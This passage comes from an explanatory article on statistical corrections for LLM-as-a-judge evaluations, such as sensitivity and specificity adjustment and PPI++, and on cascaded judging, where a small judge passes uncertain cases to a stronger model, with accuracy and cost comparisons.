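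When the judge marks single answers as right or wrong, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using two accuracies, which also come from human labels. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that the judge approves, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge approves a share p of all answers, the corrected share of right answers is

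θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that approves 72% of a chatbot's answers, this gives 0.42/0.60, or 70%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves right and wrong answers equally often. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any error in the inputs.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, measuring q₀ and q₁ once and reusing them for every chatbot made the reversal worse. Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points became a deficit of 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left intervals about 100 points wide, because J for Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09 and 0.18.

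A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

θ = Ȳ + λ(p_test − p_cal)

Ȳ is the share of correct answers in the human-labeled sample. The judge's approval rates are p_test on the unlabeled answers and p_cal on the labeled ones. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge is poor, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead, though by 15 and 14 points instead of 5. In mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, the judges' raw marks put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, and PPI++ reduced that gap to less than one point.

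PPI++ needs human labels for every model in the comparison, so it saves less work than the simpler correction appears to. Fiedler advises developers to report q₀, q₁ and J for each model. If J is low or differs between models, developers should weaken their claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most favorable result.

### A cheap first filter

A small judge doesn't have to settle every case. It can decide the easy ones and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person, which suits judges that do well on ordinary chat and badly on hard pairs. Huang and colleagues proposed such a system, CascadedEval, in their study of four judges from 2023. It measures how spread out the judge's probabilities are over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole output. It then subtracts the same quantity for the backbone, to isolate the confidence that judge training added. The less certain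 half of the cases goes to GPT-4. These are accuracies in percent:

| Test | JudgeLM alone | JudgeLM, half to GPT-4 | Auto-J alone | Auto-J, half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8 | 96.4 | 72.8 | 93.9 | 98.8 |
| JudgeLM test | 82.4 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM test | 68.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J test | 45.3 | 54.1 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
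| Average | 69.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 |

Both combinations came within two points of GPT-4 with half as many GPT-4 calls. Much of the gain comes simply from using GPT-4 on half of the cases. Sending it a random half would have given an average of about 74% with either judge, so choosing the uncertain cases added about three points. Subtracting the backbone's uncertainty made little consistent difference.

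The system can't catch a mistake that the small judge makes with confidence. Huang and colleagues did not test it on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the same judges systematically preferred the wrong answer. Li and colleagues' results for JEV suggest that this matters. When the worse answer was more elaborate, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

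Newer filters can work very well if the first judge is good. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. Li and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold in advance and sent the pairs JEV was less certain about, 31% of 1,610, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two harder sets of pairs, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded students' work and passed uncertain cases to larger ones, cutting costs by 49% to 81%. The researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, so the savings could be somewhat smaller in practice.

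A weak first judge saves almost no money. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an open model that agreed with the stronger judge on only 34% to 66% of items, depending on the benchmark. To keep accuracy high, the system had to send at least 92% of cases to the stronger judge. Li and colleagues tested eight cheap or open models as the first judge, and only JEV stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both RewardBench and JudgeBench while saving at least 30% of the fee on each. JEV is a hosted service, so it doesn't help an institution that wants a small open judge to keep its data in-house. Such an institution would have to send uncertain cases to its own staff or to a larger open model on its own machines.

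Choosing the threshold also requires local labels. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked good enough on the sample carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li and colleagues reduced that risk to about 5% by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be good enough, but this meant passing on more cases.
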